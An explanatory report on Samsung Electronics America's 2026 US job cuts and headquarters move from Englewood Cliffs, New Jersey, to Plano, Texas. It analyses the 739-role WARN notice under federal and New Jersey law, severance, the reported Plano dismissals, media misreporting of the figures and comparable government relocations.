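# Samsung's 2026 US job cuts and the move of its US headquarters from New Jersey to Texas

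## Samsung's US business and the events of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Samsung Electronics America (SEA), the subsidiary that sells Samsung's phones, televisions and home appliances in the United States, cut jobs while it prepared to move its headquarters from Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey, to Plano, Texas. The cuts became public on 19 July in Reuters' *Samsung cuts US jobs, offers relocations ahead of HQ move* (2026). Samsung told Reuters that the move affected 739 roles in Englewood Cliffs and that most of the people in them had received offers to relocate to Texas and stay with the company. One person, who claimed to be among those laid off, said that SEA had also let go about 100 workers in Plano. Other outlets added the two numbers together. ChinaTechNews' *Samsung layoffs* (2026), for example, had a headline about "over 800" affected workers. That total includes people who could have kept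 working for Samsung by moving to Texas, at least 370 of them if more than half of the 739 had offers.

### Chips, consumer products and SEA

The parent company, Samsung Electronics, is South Korean and has two main divisions. Device Solutions (DS) makes chips, mainly memory. Device eXperience (DX) makes consumer products, including phones, which come under its Mobile eXperience unit. In November 2025 Samsung made the DX head, TM Roh, co-chief executive alongside Young Hyun Jun, the head of DS (Samsung, 2025). At that point each of them also ran the largest business in his division, Roh the phones and Jun the memory chips. Samsung handed those two jobs to other executives on 20 November 2026 so that the division heads could spend more time on companywide strategy, according to *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* (Nam, 2026). Chips earned 106.5 trillion won of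 the company's 107.44 trillion won operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, or about 99% (Nam, 2026).

Samsung's American operations are split in the same way. The move to Plano concerns the headquarters of SEA, which is on the consumer side. Samsung (2026) listed televisions, soundbars, monitors and solid-state drives (storage for computers) as the American markets in which its brand ranked first. Solid-state drives are built from memory chips, but SEA only sells the drives. The chip division has its own American arm, Device Solutions America, for which Samsung (2015) opened a separate headquarters in San Jose, California.

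Samsung SDS America, the US arm of a Samsung IT services affiliate, is also moving its North American headquarters out of Ridgefield Park, New Jersey. It gave the state a separate notice of possible job cuts in June 2026, and its jobs are not among SEA's 739.

SEA's offices are in Plano, a suburb of Dallas. Samsung's chip plants, which belong to a different division, are in Central Texas, one in Austin that has operated since 1996 and a newer one in nearby Taylor. CoStar News' *Samsung ditches New Jersey HQ for Texas, fueling tax policy debate* reported that the planned cost of the Taylor plant had grown from $17 billion to $37 billion and that Samsung had a $16.5 billion contract to make car chips there for Tesla. Hundreds of employees began working from the Taylor campus in 2025, but the plant was still preparing to open in October 2026, as Cho, the head of Device Solutions America, wrote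 in *Samsung Electronics exec* (2026). Samsung also has an appliance plant in Newberry, South Carolina, which opened in 2017.

SEA could make Plano its headquarters without building anything because Samsung already had offices there. In 2019 Samsung moved teams from several offices in Plano and neighbouring Richardson into Legacy Central, a business park in Plano, and in 2023 it added a centre there for its telecoms network business, according to Dallas Innovates, a local business news site. By June 2026 Samsung had more than 400,000 square feet in two buildings at the park and more than 1,000 employees in North Texas, according to CoStar. Samsung leases the buildings from Regent Properties, which spoke to CoStar, although some early coverage said Samsung owned them.

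Plano probably had room for the whole New Jersey office, so a shortage of desks is an unlikely reason for leaving some people without an offer. It had about 1,000 people in 400,000 square feet, or about 400 square feet per worker. Another 1,000 people would bring that down to about 200, slightly less than the 225 or so in Englewood Cliffs, where about 1,200 people shared roughly 270,000 square feet. This is only a rough estimate, because laboratories and demonstration rooms may take up a good part of the Texas space.

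### From Ridgefield Park to Englewood Cliffs

Samsung has been in Bergen County, New Jersey, just across the Hudson River from New York City, since 1985. Its headquarters were in Ridgefield Park from 1992, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Celebrates Samsung’s New Offices in North Jersey* (2025). *Samsung heading for new HQ in Bergen County* (Perry, 2024) instead dates the company's arrival in the office park there to 1991, and its move into its last building in the park, 85 Challenger Road, to 2010. Samsung renewed its lease of about 235,000 square feet in that building in 2019.

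In August 2024 the consumer goods company Unilever announced that it would leave its offices at 700 Sylvan Avenue in Englewood Cliffs, also in Bergen County. Within days Samsung confirmed that SEA would take them over in the summer of 2025. The move looked long-term. Unilever had presented the building as a "workplace of the future" six years earlier, and a Samsung spokesperson told Perry that the company was proud to keep operating in the county.

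The grand opening was on 22 September 2025. Gottheimer, a Democrat who represents part of the county in Congress, attended with Senator Andy Kim, several mayors and New Jersey's lieutenant governor. Yoonie Joung, the president and chief executive of Samsung Electronics North America, also attended. Gottheimer's office said the building housed about 1,200 employees. The Press Group's *Samsung to move U.S. headquarters from Englewood Cliffs to Texas* reported that, according to the state's Economic Development Authority, Samsung received no state incentives for the move to Englewood Cliffs.

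CoStar's property data show Samsung leasing roughly 270,000 square feet, while *Samsung goes to the suburbs* (Cooke, 2026) gives 325,000, which may be the figure for the whole building. Either figure is more space than SEA had in Ridgefield Park, which would be unexpected if the company was already planning to leave New Jersey. But leases take a long time to arrange, and Samsung had settled on this one by August 2024, so the size of the offices is better evidence of its plans in 2024 than of its plans on the day the offices opened.

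### The announcement and the cuts

SEA told its staff about the move to Texas on Friday 29 May 2026, a little over eight months after the opening. The South Korean agency Yonhap first reported the news publicly the following Monday, 1 June, citing unnamed industry officials. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Move Its US Headquarters to Texas From NJ* (2026) repeated the report and added that most of the roughly 1,000 people in the New Jersey office were likely to be reassigned to Plano. Samsung confirmed the move the same day.

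*Samsung moving US headquarters from New Jersey to Texas* (Fazelpoor, 2026) quotes the statement in which Samsung announced the move. Samsung called the relocation part of a "business transformation" and said it expected to complete it by the end of 2026. In the same statement, released on the first day, it said that it would be "optimizing parts of the organization" and that this would "have an impact on our people", but it did not say how many people would be affected. Cooke, writing two days later, reported that staff expected another message that week with details about layoffs.

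Dallas Innovates wrote that the move could bring around 1,000 jobs to Plano, and Plano Magazine's *Samsung to move corporate HQ to Plano* reported that about 1,000 employees would relocate. Both were citing other reports, and the figure matches the estimated headcount of the Englewood Cliffs office. That many people would have moved only if SEA had kept every job and every worker had agreed to go, and Samsung had promised neither. In the Plano Magazine article, a company official says that Samsung would decide "workforce allocation" after a review.

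Employees learned some results of that review a month later, on 30 June, when SEA notified some of them of an "enterprise-wide reduction-in-force", according to documents that Reuters saw. A reduction in force permanently eliminates a group of jobs, and "enterprise-wide" suggests that this one extended beyond the office that was closing. The reported dismissals in Plano fit that reading, since nobody there needed to relocate. Reuters also found LinkedIn posts by more than 30 workers, in Texas, New Jersey and a few other places, who said that SEA had let them go or that they had left in the previous couple of weeks.

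Reuters first reported this on Sunday 19 July. The figure of 739 also comes from that report, and Samsung supplied it in a statement the same day. Reuters could not establish how many people SEA had dismissed in total.

### How large the workforce is

Coverage of the move gives several headcounts for different groups of people, including two for SEA in New Jersey. Gottheimer's office gave a figure of about 1,200 in September 2025, which Reuters used in July. Press coverage in June 2026 put the number at about 1,000, mostly citing "multiple reports" or Korean media. Nobody has explained the difference. Some people may have left in the eight months between, or one figure may be a looser estimate. The 739 roles are about 62% of 1,200 and 74% of 1,000, so the move affected well over half of the office on either count.

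The only staffing figure for Plano is CoStar's "more than 1,000" employees in North Texas. If the report of about 100 dismissals in Plano is right, SEA let go up to a tenth of the staff at the site it was expanding into a headquarters.

Samsung Electronics had 11,770 employees in the United States at the end of 2025. The 739 roles are about 6% of that total, but the percentage is not very useful because the total includes chip division workers whom the move does not affect. SEA's own national headcount would be the right comparison, but Samsung does not seem to have published one. The two office sites together suggest at least 2,000 people, not counting sales staff elsewhere.

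Cho gives an even larger number, writing that Samsung's US facilities "support more than 175,000 jobs". That figure is an estimate of economic impact, about fifteen times Samsung Electronics' US workforce, and is unrelated to the size of the cuts.

### Where the move stands in December 2026

Samsung gave itself until the end of 2026 to complete the move. As of early December, the move is probably unfinished, and there appears to be no public announcement of its completion or word of a delay.

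There have been only small traces of the move since the summer. On 13 August SEA registered a building project with the state of Texas, which reviews such work for disabled access. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the project as a remodel "to relocate private offices and workstations" at a facility named "Samsung HQ Plano". The work was planned to run from 1 September to 1 October and cost $75,000. It covers 2,500 square feet, well under 1% of Samsung's space at Legacy Central, so it may provide rooms for a few managers but hardly for several hundred people arriving from New Jersey. The state had completed its review of the project, but that does not prove the work was done. The filing does show that by August SEA was treating Plano as its headquarters and planned to rearrange offices there.

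CoStar reported in June that SEA would leave 700 Sylvan Avenue in New Jersey by the end of the year. Unilever still owns the property, and Samsung had not announced any plans for the campus when The Press Group wrote about it.

The number of job losses is also unsettled because the move is unfinished. A worker who accepted a relocation offer in the summer could still be working in Englewood Cliffs in December, or could have since decided not to go. Samsung does not appear to have published how many people accepted or how many have arrived in Plano.

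## Layoff filings and what the figure of 739 counts

*Samsung Electronics America to reduce workforce by 739 in New Jersey* (Jin, 2026) takes its figure from a WARN notice that Reuters reviewed, and Samsung confirmed the number to Reuters. A WARN notice is the advance warning that large US employers must give their workers and the state before a mass layoff, closing or transfer. The name comes from the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988.

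Samsung told Reuters in a statement on Friday 17 July that most of the affected employees in New Jersey had relocation offers and that calling the changes layoffs was incorrect. The statement gave no number. When Samsung supplied the figure two days later, it acknowledged that it had let some of those people go. Gilbert (2026), writing for a legal trade publication, described the same group as more than 700 staff who would either move states or lose their jobs. That is probably the most accurate short description, given the rules on who goes into a WARN notice.

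### Who counts under federal law

The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* requires businesses with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice before a "plant closing" or a "mass layoff". Both terms apply to offices as well as factories. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, in which 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs within 30 days. This category fits SEA best because the company is leaving Englewood Cliffs.

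The notice goes to the state, the local government and each "affected employee" (or to a union, if there is one). Affected employees are those who "may reasonably be expected to experience an employment loss", so the employer has to predict who they will be. Most terminations count as an employment loss, but retirements, dismissals for cause and voluntary departures do not.

A special rule for relocations depends on distance. If the employer offers a transfer within reasonable commuting distance, the worker has no employment loss, even if he or she turns the offer down. If the new job is farther away, the worker has no employment loss only if he or she accepts the offer within 30 days of receiving it or of the closing or layoff, whichever is later. In both cases the break between the two jobs can last no more than six months.

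Plano is more than 1,000 miles from Englewood Cliffs, so an offer of a job there removes a worker from the federal count only if the worker accepts it. The deadline for accepting is 30 days after the offer or 30 days after the New Jersey job ends, whichever is later. If a worker received an offer on 30 June 2026 and the New Jersey job ended on 31 December, the last day of Samsung's timetable for the move, the deadline would be 30 January 2027. If Samsung kept the offer open, the worker could accept in January and still have no employment loss. SEA would have had to send its federal notice by 1 November, about three months before it could be sure of the worker's answer.

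An employer in that position has good reason to list too many people. Listing someone who later moves to Texas does the employer almost no harm, but workers who lose their jobs without proper notice can sue for back pay and benefits for each day of the violation, up to 60 days.

### Who counts under New Jersey law

New Jersey has a stricter law, the Millville Dallas Airmotive Plant Job Loss Notification Act, which requires 90 days' notice and, unlike federal law, severance pay. The state and federal notice periods run at the same time, so an employer that gives 90 days' notice also meets the federal rule.

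The state law applies to a "transfer of operations" as well as to closings and mass layoffs, so a company that moves an office out of New Jersey can owe notice even if it hopes to take most of its staff along. Employers must notify the state, the municipality, any union and "each employee whose employment is to be terminated", according to the New Jersey Department of Labor's *File a WARN Notice*.

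New Jersey's definition of "termination of employment" makes an exception for workers offered the same job or one with equivalent status, pay and benefits. The new job must also be in New Jersey and no more than 50 miles from the previous workplace. A job in Plano doesn't qualify because it meets neither location requirement.

The state law has no counterpart to the federal rule on accepting a distant job. An employee who accepts the offer and keeps working in Plano has not lost a job in the ordinary sense, and SEA would presumably owe that person no severance. But this becomes clear only after the employee has moved. On the day of the filing, an employee who has not yet answered an offer in Texas still has a New Jersey job that is due to end.

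### Why the 739 can include people with offers

Under both laws, then, SEA could properly list people it had offered jobs in Plano. This is an inference from the rules, because the Reuters reports do not reproduce the notice or explain how SEA compiled its list. Samsung's account supports this inference, since the company used the same number, 739, for a group in which most people had offers.

The June notice from Samsung SDS America, the IT services affiliate, also supports it. According to Reuters' *Samsung cuts U.S. jobs, offers relocations ahead of HQ move*, the notice covered 179 roles that the affiliate could cut. Samsung said these changes came from the affiliate's own move and were unrelated to layoffs or restructuring. If that is right, a New Jersey notice can include many people whom the employer wants to keep. But Samsung has an interest in describing the notice that way, and it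 does not appear to have published how many people in the 179 roles had relocation offers.

The figure of 739 most likely counts people whose jobs in Englewood Cliffs were due to end. The number laid off will depend on how many of those offered a move to Texas accept it.

The list also omits about 260 to 460 people if the New Jersey office had 1,000 to 1,200 employees. JBizNews' *New Jersey’s 11.5% Corporate Tax Pushes Samsung to Texas* (2026) reported that a smaller group would stay behind to handle local operations, and those people would have no reason to be on the list. It also reported that in late May SEA gave staff two weeks to say whether they were willing to relocate, with details about individual jobs to follow by the end of June. Both details may help explain the gap, but the article gives no source for either, so they are fairly weak evidence.

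If the second detail is right, SEA already knew roughly who wanted to move when it sent notices on 30 June. It could have left off the list the employees who were surest about moving, as federal law allows when an employer does not reasonably expect someone to lose a job. The list would then consist mostly of people who were undecided, unwilling or without an offer, and a large share of the 739 would probably lose their jobs. If SEA instead listed everyone whose job was moving, the share could be much smaller, and the published facts do not show which it did.

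### When the jobs end

News coverage of the notice does not give end dates for the jobs. The best starting point for estimating them is 30 June, when SEA notified some employees of a reduction in force. New Jersey law requires 90 days' notice, so the earliest SEA could have ended those employees' jobs with full notice was 28 September 2026. The 60-day federal notice period would have ended on 29 August.

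The Next Web's *Samsung cuts 739 New Jersey jobs* (2026) stated that SEA notified all 739 people on 30 June. Reuters, whose reporters saw the documents, wrote only that "some employees" were notified that day. The 90 days ran from the date of notice, so for someone notified on 17 July, for example, they ended on 15 October.

These are minimum periods, and employers sometimes give much more notice. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *2026 WARN Notices* lists a notice from the Swiss bank UBS in Weehawken, posted in November 2025, for 58 jobs that were to end in November 2026. Employers can also spread layoffs over several dates. The health company Optum Care listed 390 workers on one notice, with 377 of the jobs ending on 2 February 2026 and the other 13 on five later dates. SEA could likewise have let some people go in the autumn and kept others until the office closed.

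The timing of SEA's notice suggests that it planned to end some jobs early. If every job had been due to last until 31 December, 90 days' notice would have been due by 2 October. SEA had filed by mid-July, about eleven weeks earlier. It may have wanted to give people more time to think about moving, but it had also begun a reduction in force that went beyond the relocation.

Some SEA workers posted on LinkedIn in July that the company had let them go. These posts are consistent with the 90-day rule, because an employer can tell people to stop work at once and keep them on the payroll until the notice period ends. A worker who posted about losing a job in July could therefore remain an employee until late September.

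### What severance the law requires

New Jersey's formula is one week's pay for each full year of service. A worker who earns $2,000 a week and has been at SEA for eight years and eleven months would receive $16,000, because only the eight full years count. If the employer gives less than 90 days' notice, it owes another four weeks' pay, which would bring this worker's total to $24,000.

A company can pay more than this minimum. According to The Next Web, Samsung has not disclosed its severance terms for people who choose not to move.

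Federal law has no such formula, and an employer that gives the full 60 days' notice owes nothing further under it. A worker in Plano with the same pay and the same eight years of service therefore has no right to severance under either law, although Samsung may offer it as company policy or under a contract.

### Whether refusing to move counts as leaving voluntarily

Because of the severance rules, it matters how the law treats a New Jersey worker who declines to move to Plano. Both laws exclude voluntary departures. In its statement, Samsung rejected the word "layoffs" and cited "employees who are unable to relocate" as one way its workforce might change. A company could go further and argue that anyone who refuses a good job in Texas has chosen to leave.

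The wording of the federal law makes that argument hard to defend. Under the law's separate rule for distant transfers, a worker avoids an employment loss only by accepting the transfer. If refusing already counted as a voluntary departure, workers would have no employment loss whether they accepted or refused, and the requirement to accept would have no effect. Courts usually avoid reading a law in a way that leaves part of it without effect.

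New Jersey's 50-mile limit leads to the same conclusion. The legislature excluded workers who have an equivalent offer inside the state and within that distance. The limit would have little purpose if turning down a job at any distance counted as leaving voluntarily. A worker who declines to move to Plano and stays until SEA ends the New Jersey job has therefore most likely had a termination of employment, and SEA would owe that person severance.

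Other cases are less clear. A worker who finds a new job in July and resigns before SEA has set an end date looks much more like a voluntary departure. So does one who leaves for another job in August when the New Jersey job would have lasted until December. A worker who accepts the move in July but changes their mind in November is harder to classify. That worker met the federal condition by accepting in time, but New Jersey has no rule about acceptance, so the answer might depend on what the worker and SEA had agreed and whether the New Jersey job still existed.

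The state's labour department cannot settle such a dispute. It says on its website that it has no enforcement or rulemaking authority under the act, and that its role is to provide the notice form and send a team to help workers with benefits and job searches. A worker who thought SEA had wrongly withheld severance would have to go to court.

Samsung's objection to the word "layoffs" is therefore fair for people who move to Texas, but not for those who had no offer, and probably not for those who refused one.

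### Why the Plano dismissals may need no notice

The reported dismissals in Plano, about 100 according to one worker, fall under different rules because Texas has no layoff-notice law stricter than the federal WARN Act. The Texas Workforce Commission receives and publishes the notices that employers issue under that act.

SEA is not closing its Plano offices, so the main question is whether the dismissals were a "mass layoff" under federal law. A cut of 500 or more full-time workers at one site within 30 days always qualifies. A smaller cut qualifies only if it affects at least 50 full-time workers and at least 33% of the site's full-time staff. One hundred dismissals meet the 50-worker test, but they meet the 33% test only at a site with about 300 or fewer full-time employees.

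If Samsung's 1,000 or more employees in North Texas all worked full time at the Plano site, SEA could have dismissed over 300 of them without reaching the notice threshold. The total would be about the same if the two buildings at Legacy Central count as separate sites with about 500 people each, because the threshold at each would be about 165, a third of its staff. So the lack of a Texas notice would not be evidence against the worker's account.

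Under the federal law, shutting down one "operating unit" within a site also counts as a plant closing if at least 50 jobs are lost, whatever the size of the rest of the workforce. If SEA had closed a whole team of 50 or more in Plano, it would have owed notice. The worker described dismissals of staff from the mobile division and others, which makes such a closing somewhat less likely.

The law also adds together smaller rounds of cuts at the same site within 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. This stops a company from avoiding notice by dismissing people in batches. But with 1,000 full-time staff in Plano, SEA would have had to let go about 230 more people within the 90 days to reach the one-third threshold.

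It is unclear from Texas records whether Samsung filed a layoff notice there. The US WARN notice dataset's *Texas WARN notices* (2026), which republishes state data, had no Samsung entry among its latest notices when it was updated on 25 September. But those notices ran from 21 July to 15 September, and SEA began notifying people on 30 June. The dataset counts nine Texas notices in June, covering 1,160 workers, but doesn't name the employers in that total.

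### SEA's notice in 2024

SEA had also filed a notice two years earlier. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *2024 WARN Notices* lists 125 SEA workers in Ridgefield Park, with jobs ending between 26 and 31 December 2024. The state posted the notice in September, about a month after Samsung confirmed that it would move to Englewood Cliffs.

The local move is unlikely to have caused those cuts. Under the New Jersey rules, moving an employee's job the few miles to Englewood Cliffs would not by itself have counted as a termination, because the employee still had an equivalent position inside the state and within 50 miles. SEA probably intended to eliminate the 125 jobs. If so, it was cutting staff in New Jersey about 20 months before it announced the move to Texas.

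The 2026 notice covers 739 people, almost six times the 125 in the earlier notice, but the comparison is not a fair measure of how much worse the cuts became because most of the 739 could have stayed with the company by moving to Texas. Few if any of the people in the earlier notice could have kept their jobs by moving to the new office.

Judging by the earlier dates, SEA seems to have filed fairly close to the legal deadline, since a worker whose job was to end on 26 December needed notice by 27 September to get the full 90 days. If it did the same in 2026, the first jobs in Englewood Cliffs ended in late September or October, well before the move was due to be completed.

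### How far to trust the public lists

New Jersey's public list has columns for the company, the city, the month of posting, the effective dates and the number of workers, but not for relocation offers. An employer dismissing 739 people would have the same entry as one offering most of them jobs in another state.

The list is also a record of plans, and employers can change or withdraw a notice by emailing a letter to the department. Rutgers Bloustein School's *100 companies announced 13,300 layoffs in NJ in 2024* (2025) noted that not everyone in the 2024 total was necessarily out of work. A YMCA in Wayne had listed 157 people, many of whom got their jobs back. The number of Samsung workers who lose their jobs could likewise fall below 739 as some accept offers, without any correction to the published figure.

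A notice can also cover people who don't work at the location it lists. New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, reported that the telecoms company Verizon had cut 1,319 jobs under a notice for Basking Ridge, although the people affected worked all over the state. SEA's notice may similarly include people who reported to Englewood Cliffs but worked elsewhere. If so, the move affected a slightly smaller share of the office than the usual calculation gives.

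The 739 roles at SEA and the 179 at Samsung SDS America add up to 918 in New Jersey, and the reported dismissals in Plano would bring the total to more than 1,000. But that total would cover two companies and, like the widely reported "over 800", would count people who had offers together with people who had already lost their jobs.

Commercial trackers, which copy notices from state websites, are less reliable still. In August 2026, WARN Firehose's *Samsung Electronics America Layoffs* listed only two SEA notices, the one for 125 workers in New Jersey and a 2015 notice for 42 in New York. The page's answer to whether SEA was laying people off in 2026 was that the company had "no 2026 WARN notices on record", although Reuters had reported on the notice for 739 jobs about three weeks earlier.

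## What Samsung, its internal documents and its workers said

Most of what is publicly known about the cuts comes from two Reuters reports published on 19 July. In the first, Jin covered the WARN notice and a statement Samsung made on Friday 17 July. The second is the better guide to how many people lost their jobs. Reuters based it on a new statement from Samsung, internal documents, LinkedIn posts and two people who knew about the cuts.

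### Samsung's two statements

In both statements, Samsung said it had offered relocation to most of the affected New Jersey employees. On Sunday it also admitted that it had let others go. The second report does not mention Samsung's Friday objection to the word "layoffs". Samsung may have dropped the objection, or Reuters may have left it out.

Both reports quote Samsung as saying that the process "may lead to changes in our workforce structure". Samsung gave two examples: employees who cannot relocate, and "certain functions that are optimized" to fit business priorities. The second sounds like jobs that SEA would cut wherever its headquarters were, so even on Friday Samsung had left room for layoffs unrelated to the move. The word "may" is also odd, because SEA had told some employees about a reduction in force on 30 June, 17 days earlier.

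Samsung's admission that SEA let people go is probably the most reliable evidence in either report, because Samsung knows whom it dismissed and had just been arguing that these were not layoffs. Its claim about the offers is more self-serving but still likely to be true, since hundreds of people in Englewood Cliffs could have contradicted it. The claim's vagueness is a bigger problem. "A majority" could mean 51% or 95%, and neither report gives the terms of the offers, such as pay or help with moving costs.

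Samsung later said it had reported 739 jobs because state rules required it to count every job affected by a workforce reduction or a transfer of operations, according to Digital Citizen's *Samsung US Headquarters Move Affects 739 Positions as Company Clarifies Layoff Figures*. That fits the rules on layoff notices, but the article is second-hand and gives no date for the explanation. Digital Citizen also wrote that Samsung had not given a full breakdown of how many people had accepted offers, declined them or been dismissed. Those three numbers would show how many jobs were lost in New Jersey because of the move.

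### The notice of 30 June and the LinkedIn posts

In a June notice to its employees, almost three weeks before the cuts became news, SEA announced an "enterprise-wide reduction-in-force" and said there were a "significant number of impacts". The notice is therefore better evidence of what SEA thought it was doing than a statement prepared for the press.

The notice is hard to reconcile with Samsung's Friday objection unless Samsung objected only to calling the whole New Jersey group laid off. Even then, rejecting the word altogether was misleading while a reduction in force was under way.

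The notice is much less useful for estimating the scale of the cuts, because the passages Reuters quoted contain no number and "impacts" could refer to people, jobs or whole teams.

More than 30 workers posted on LinkedIn about losing their jobs, including senior sales and marketing staff in both Texas and New Jersey. People seldom have a reason to invent a dismissal where future employers will see it, so the posts are good evidence that the cuts reached several places and some senior jobs. They also support the notice's description of the cuts as "enterprise-wide".

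Reuters's count of 30 includes people who said only that they had left the company, so it does not establish that at least 30 were dismissed. It is also a poor guide to the total, because many people who lose a job never announce it online. Thirty posts would be one for every five people if SEA let go 150, or one for every 15 if it let go 450, and neither rate would be surprising.

### The figure for Plano

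The figure of about 100 dismissals in Plano is the least well supported of the main numbers. Its only source is one anonymous worker, who would know about their own dismissal and perhaps those of close colleagues, but would probably have to get a count for the whole office from someone else, such as a manager. Reuters did not explain how the worker knew the figure, and Samsung neither confirmed nor disputed it in the statement as Reuters reported it.

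There is no particular reason to doubt the worker. The notice and the LinkedIn posts both suggest cuts outside New Jersey, and Reuters evidently found the person credible enough to quote. But 100 is a round number and may have been an estimate, so the true figure could easily be 70 or 150.

Other outlets made the claim sound firmer than it was. Reuters wrote "some 100 workers". *Samsung cuts U.S. jobs, offers relocations ahead of HQ move*, a version of the same report, uses that wording in its main text, but its summary gives "at least 100", which turns an estimate into a minimum. ChinaTechNews attributed the figure to "a person familiar with the matter", without disclosing that the source was a dismissed worker.

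Reports also differed on who lost their jobs. Reuters wrote that the 100 included mobile staff. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung fires hundreds of people from its US consumer electronics business*, wrote that they were said to be primarily from the mobile division, and Digital Citizen connected all of them with mobile operations. The original report does not support these narrower descriptions. The difference could matter under the federal notice rules, which treat the closing of a whole unit separately.

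### The breakdown of "over 800"

The "over 800" total, more exactly about 839, combines affected roles with reported dismissals, but Samsung's statement puts an upper limit on the dismissals. If at least 370 of the 739 people in New Jersey had offers, at most 369 had none. Adding the reported cuts in Plano brings the maximum to about 469. The table shows that case and two illustrative ones, in which 75% and 90% of the New Jersey group had offers, because Samsung gave no percentage.

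| Share of the 739 with offers | People with offers | People without offers | People without offers, plus about 100 in Plano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 370 | 369 | 469 |
| 75% | 554 | 185 | 285 |
| 90% | 665 | 74 | 174 |

SEA could therefore have dismissed outright at most 31% of its New Jersey office if 1,200 people worked there, or 37% if about 1,000 did, the number Bloomberg reported in June.

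All of these figures are from before anyone turned down an offer to move to Texas. Each refusal would add one to the number out of work, and the total would reach 839 only if every offer were refused. "Over 800" would therefore be a fair count of lost jobs at the two offices only if almost everyone with an offer refused it.

The maximum of 469 also leaves out anyone SEA dismissed elsewhere in the country. The LinkedIn posts suggest there were a few such people, but there is no estimate of how many.

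Samsung said only that "a majority" had offers, which is a slight reason to suspect that the share was not very high. The company was trying to persuade reporters that these were not layoffs, and a figure such as 90% would have helped its case. However, companies often prefer not to publish staffing details, and SEA may still have been making offers.

### How affected roles became firings

Some of the confusion began with the first Reuters report, in which Jin wrote that SEA was "reducing its workforce by 739 jobs". That was a natural reading of a layoff notice before Samsung had explained the number. In the second report, "739 roles" "have been affected", and the headline mentions relocations as well as cuts. Many outlets used the new information but kept the earlier interpretation.

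For example, the summary of Farooqui's article states that Samsung "has confirmed that it has let go 739 workers", but Samsung had not confirmed this. Farooqui then correctly reported that most of the 739 had relocation offers, but also wrote that the company had "now let go around 60% of the entire workforce at that site". These two statements are consistent only if workers offered a job in Texas count as dismissed.

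Hess (2026), in *Samsung to cut over 800 US jobs amid market headwinds*, treated the combined total as US job cuts. A New Jersey job that moves to Texas is still a US job, so the headline would be accurate only if SEA eliminated nearly all of the 739 positions or did not fill them in Plano.

A milder case is *Samsung Electronics America to cut over 700 roles amid move to Texas*, where Tilo (2026) wrote that SEA "has cut more than 700 jobs in New Jersey" before mentioning the offers. People Matters used a similar headline, *Samsung cuts 739 New Jersey jobs as US headquarters moves to Texas*. Both wordings are defensible if the subject is New Jersey's economy, because the state loses a job whether its holder moves to Plano or becomes unemployed. But many readers would think that more than 700 people had been dismissed.

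The Next Web made the opposite mistake in its opening paragraph by saying that all 739 people could choose between following the company to Texas and looking for other work. Those without an offer did not have that choice. The article later correctly reports Samsung's claim that a majority had offers.

Other coverage was more careful. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung cuts hundreds of US consumer electronics jobs* listed 739 "affected" roles and kept the Plano dismissals separate. PhoneArena said Samsung had not disclosed how many workers it had laid off. Both used the same Reuters report as the outlets that got it wrong.

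Some headlines also added a motive. Allwork.Space republished the Reuters text under a headline about Samsung "redirecting resources toward AI chips". In the text, a current SEA employee spoke of Samsung focusing resources on chips while describing what workers feared would happen next. Samsung itself said it wanted "stronger collaboration" and more of its teams together in "a growing technology and AI ecosystem".

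### Fears of a merger between product divisions

The same SEA employee told Reuters that workers were worried about more layoffs and about Samsung combining its appliance, home entertainment and mobile divisions. Merging divisions usually removes overlapping jobs, and a sales company like SEA could be especially vulnerable to such cuts. If separate teams sell phones, televisions and refrigerators to the same retailers, one team might do much of that work.

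This is one person's account of colleagues' worries, so it is weak evidence of any plan. But the worries were reasonable, because SEA had just announced cuts across the company and Samsung's consumer businesses were under financial pressure.

Samsung replied that there was currently no "broad, global restructuring" under way in its consumer product business. This is Reuters' paraphrase, so the exact phrasing may not mean much, but the denial was fairly narrow. It is consistent with a reorganisation limited to the United States or a merger that began later. It is also consistent with the June notice, because "enterprise-wide" in a notice from SEA most likely refers to SEA and not to Samsung's worldwide operations.

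Later events give Samsung's reply some support. When the company changed its senior managers on 20 November, it named a new head of the mobile business, so it was evidently still running phones as a separate business. The appointment does not rule out combining appliances with televisions, or combining sales teams within SEA, and Samsung could still merge the divisions later.

### From August to December 2026

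No further round of layoffs at SEA seems to have become public between August and early December 2026. Samsung also does not appear to have added to its July explanations.

The lack of news is only weak evidence that the cuts had stopped. The Plano dismissals became known because a worker spoke to a reporter, and SEA could probably make another cut of that size there without filing a notice. In New Jersey, many of the remaining departures would need no new announcement because those workers were already counted among the 739. For example, a worker who turned down the move to Texas in July and left in October would have lost their job without making news.

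## How many workers follow a relocated employer

Samsung has not published how many workers accepted a move to Texas or made clear what SEA offered those who agreed to go. The Jerusalem Post's *Relocate or resign* mentions a "relocation package" but gives no details. In the June statement quoted by Fazelpoor, Samsung promised only "support to those affected", which could mean anything from moving costs to help finding another job.

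Other long-distance moves are the best available guide to the final number of job losses. Companies seldom publish how many workers agree to relocate, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined in detail two government relocations in which most of the staff stayed behind.

### The Bureau of Land Management's move to Colorado

In July 2019, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land mainly in the western states, announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington, D.C., to Grand Junction, Colorado, and spread most headquarters jobs across offices in 11 western states. According to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021), 41 of the 176 people who needed to relocate (23%) accepted. The other 135 left their positions, 18 of them before receiving a formal relocation letter.

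The bureau sent those letters on 12 November 2019 and gave staff 30 days to answer. It treated silence as a refusal. People who accepted had another 90 days to report to their new office.

The early answers did not predict the final count well. An earlier GAO report cited a bureau document from January 2020 in which 90 of 179 staff had accepted, but the final count was fewer than half that number. Many people probably said yes and then changed their minds or found other work, although the bureau may also have changed how it counted. Any total SEA had in the summer could likewise have been much too high by December.

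Officials and reporters also described the Bureau of Land Management's staff losses in misleading ways. A January document from the bureau listed 81 people who had declined to move or left. In late February 2020, its acting director, William Pendley, told GAO that employees had declined in only a "handful of cases", according to The Hill's *Government watchdog blasts limited planning behind BLM relocation*.

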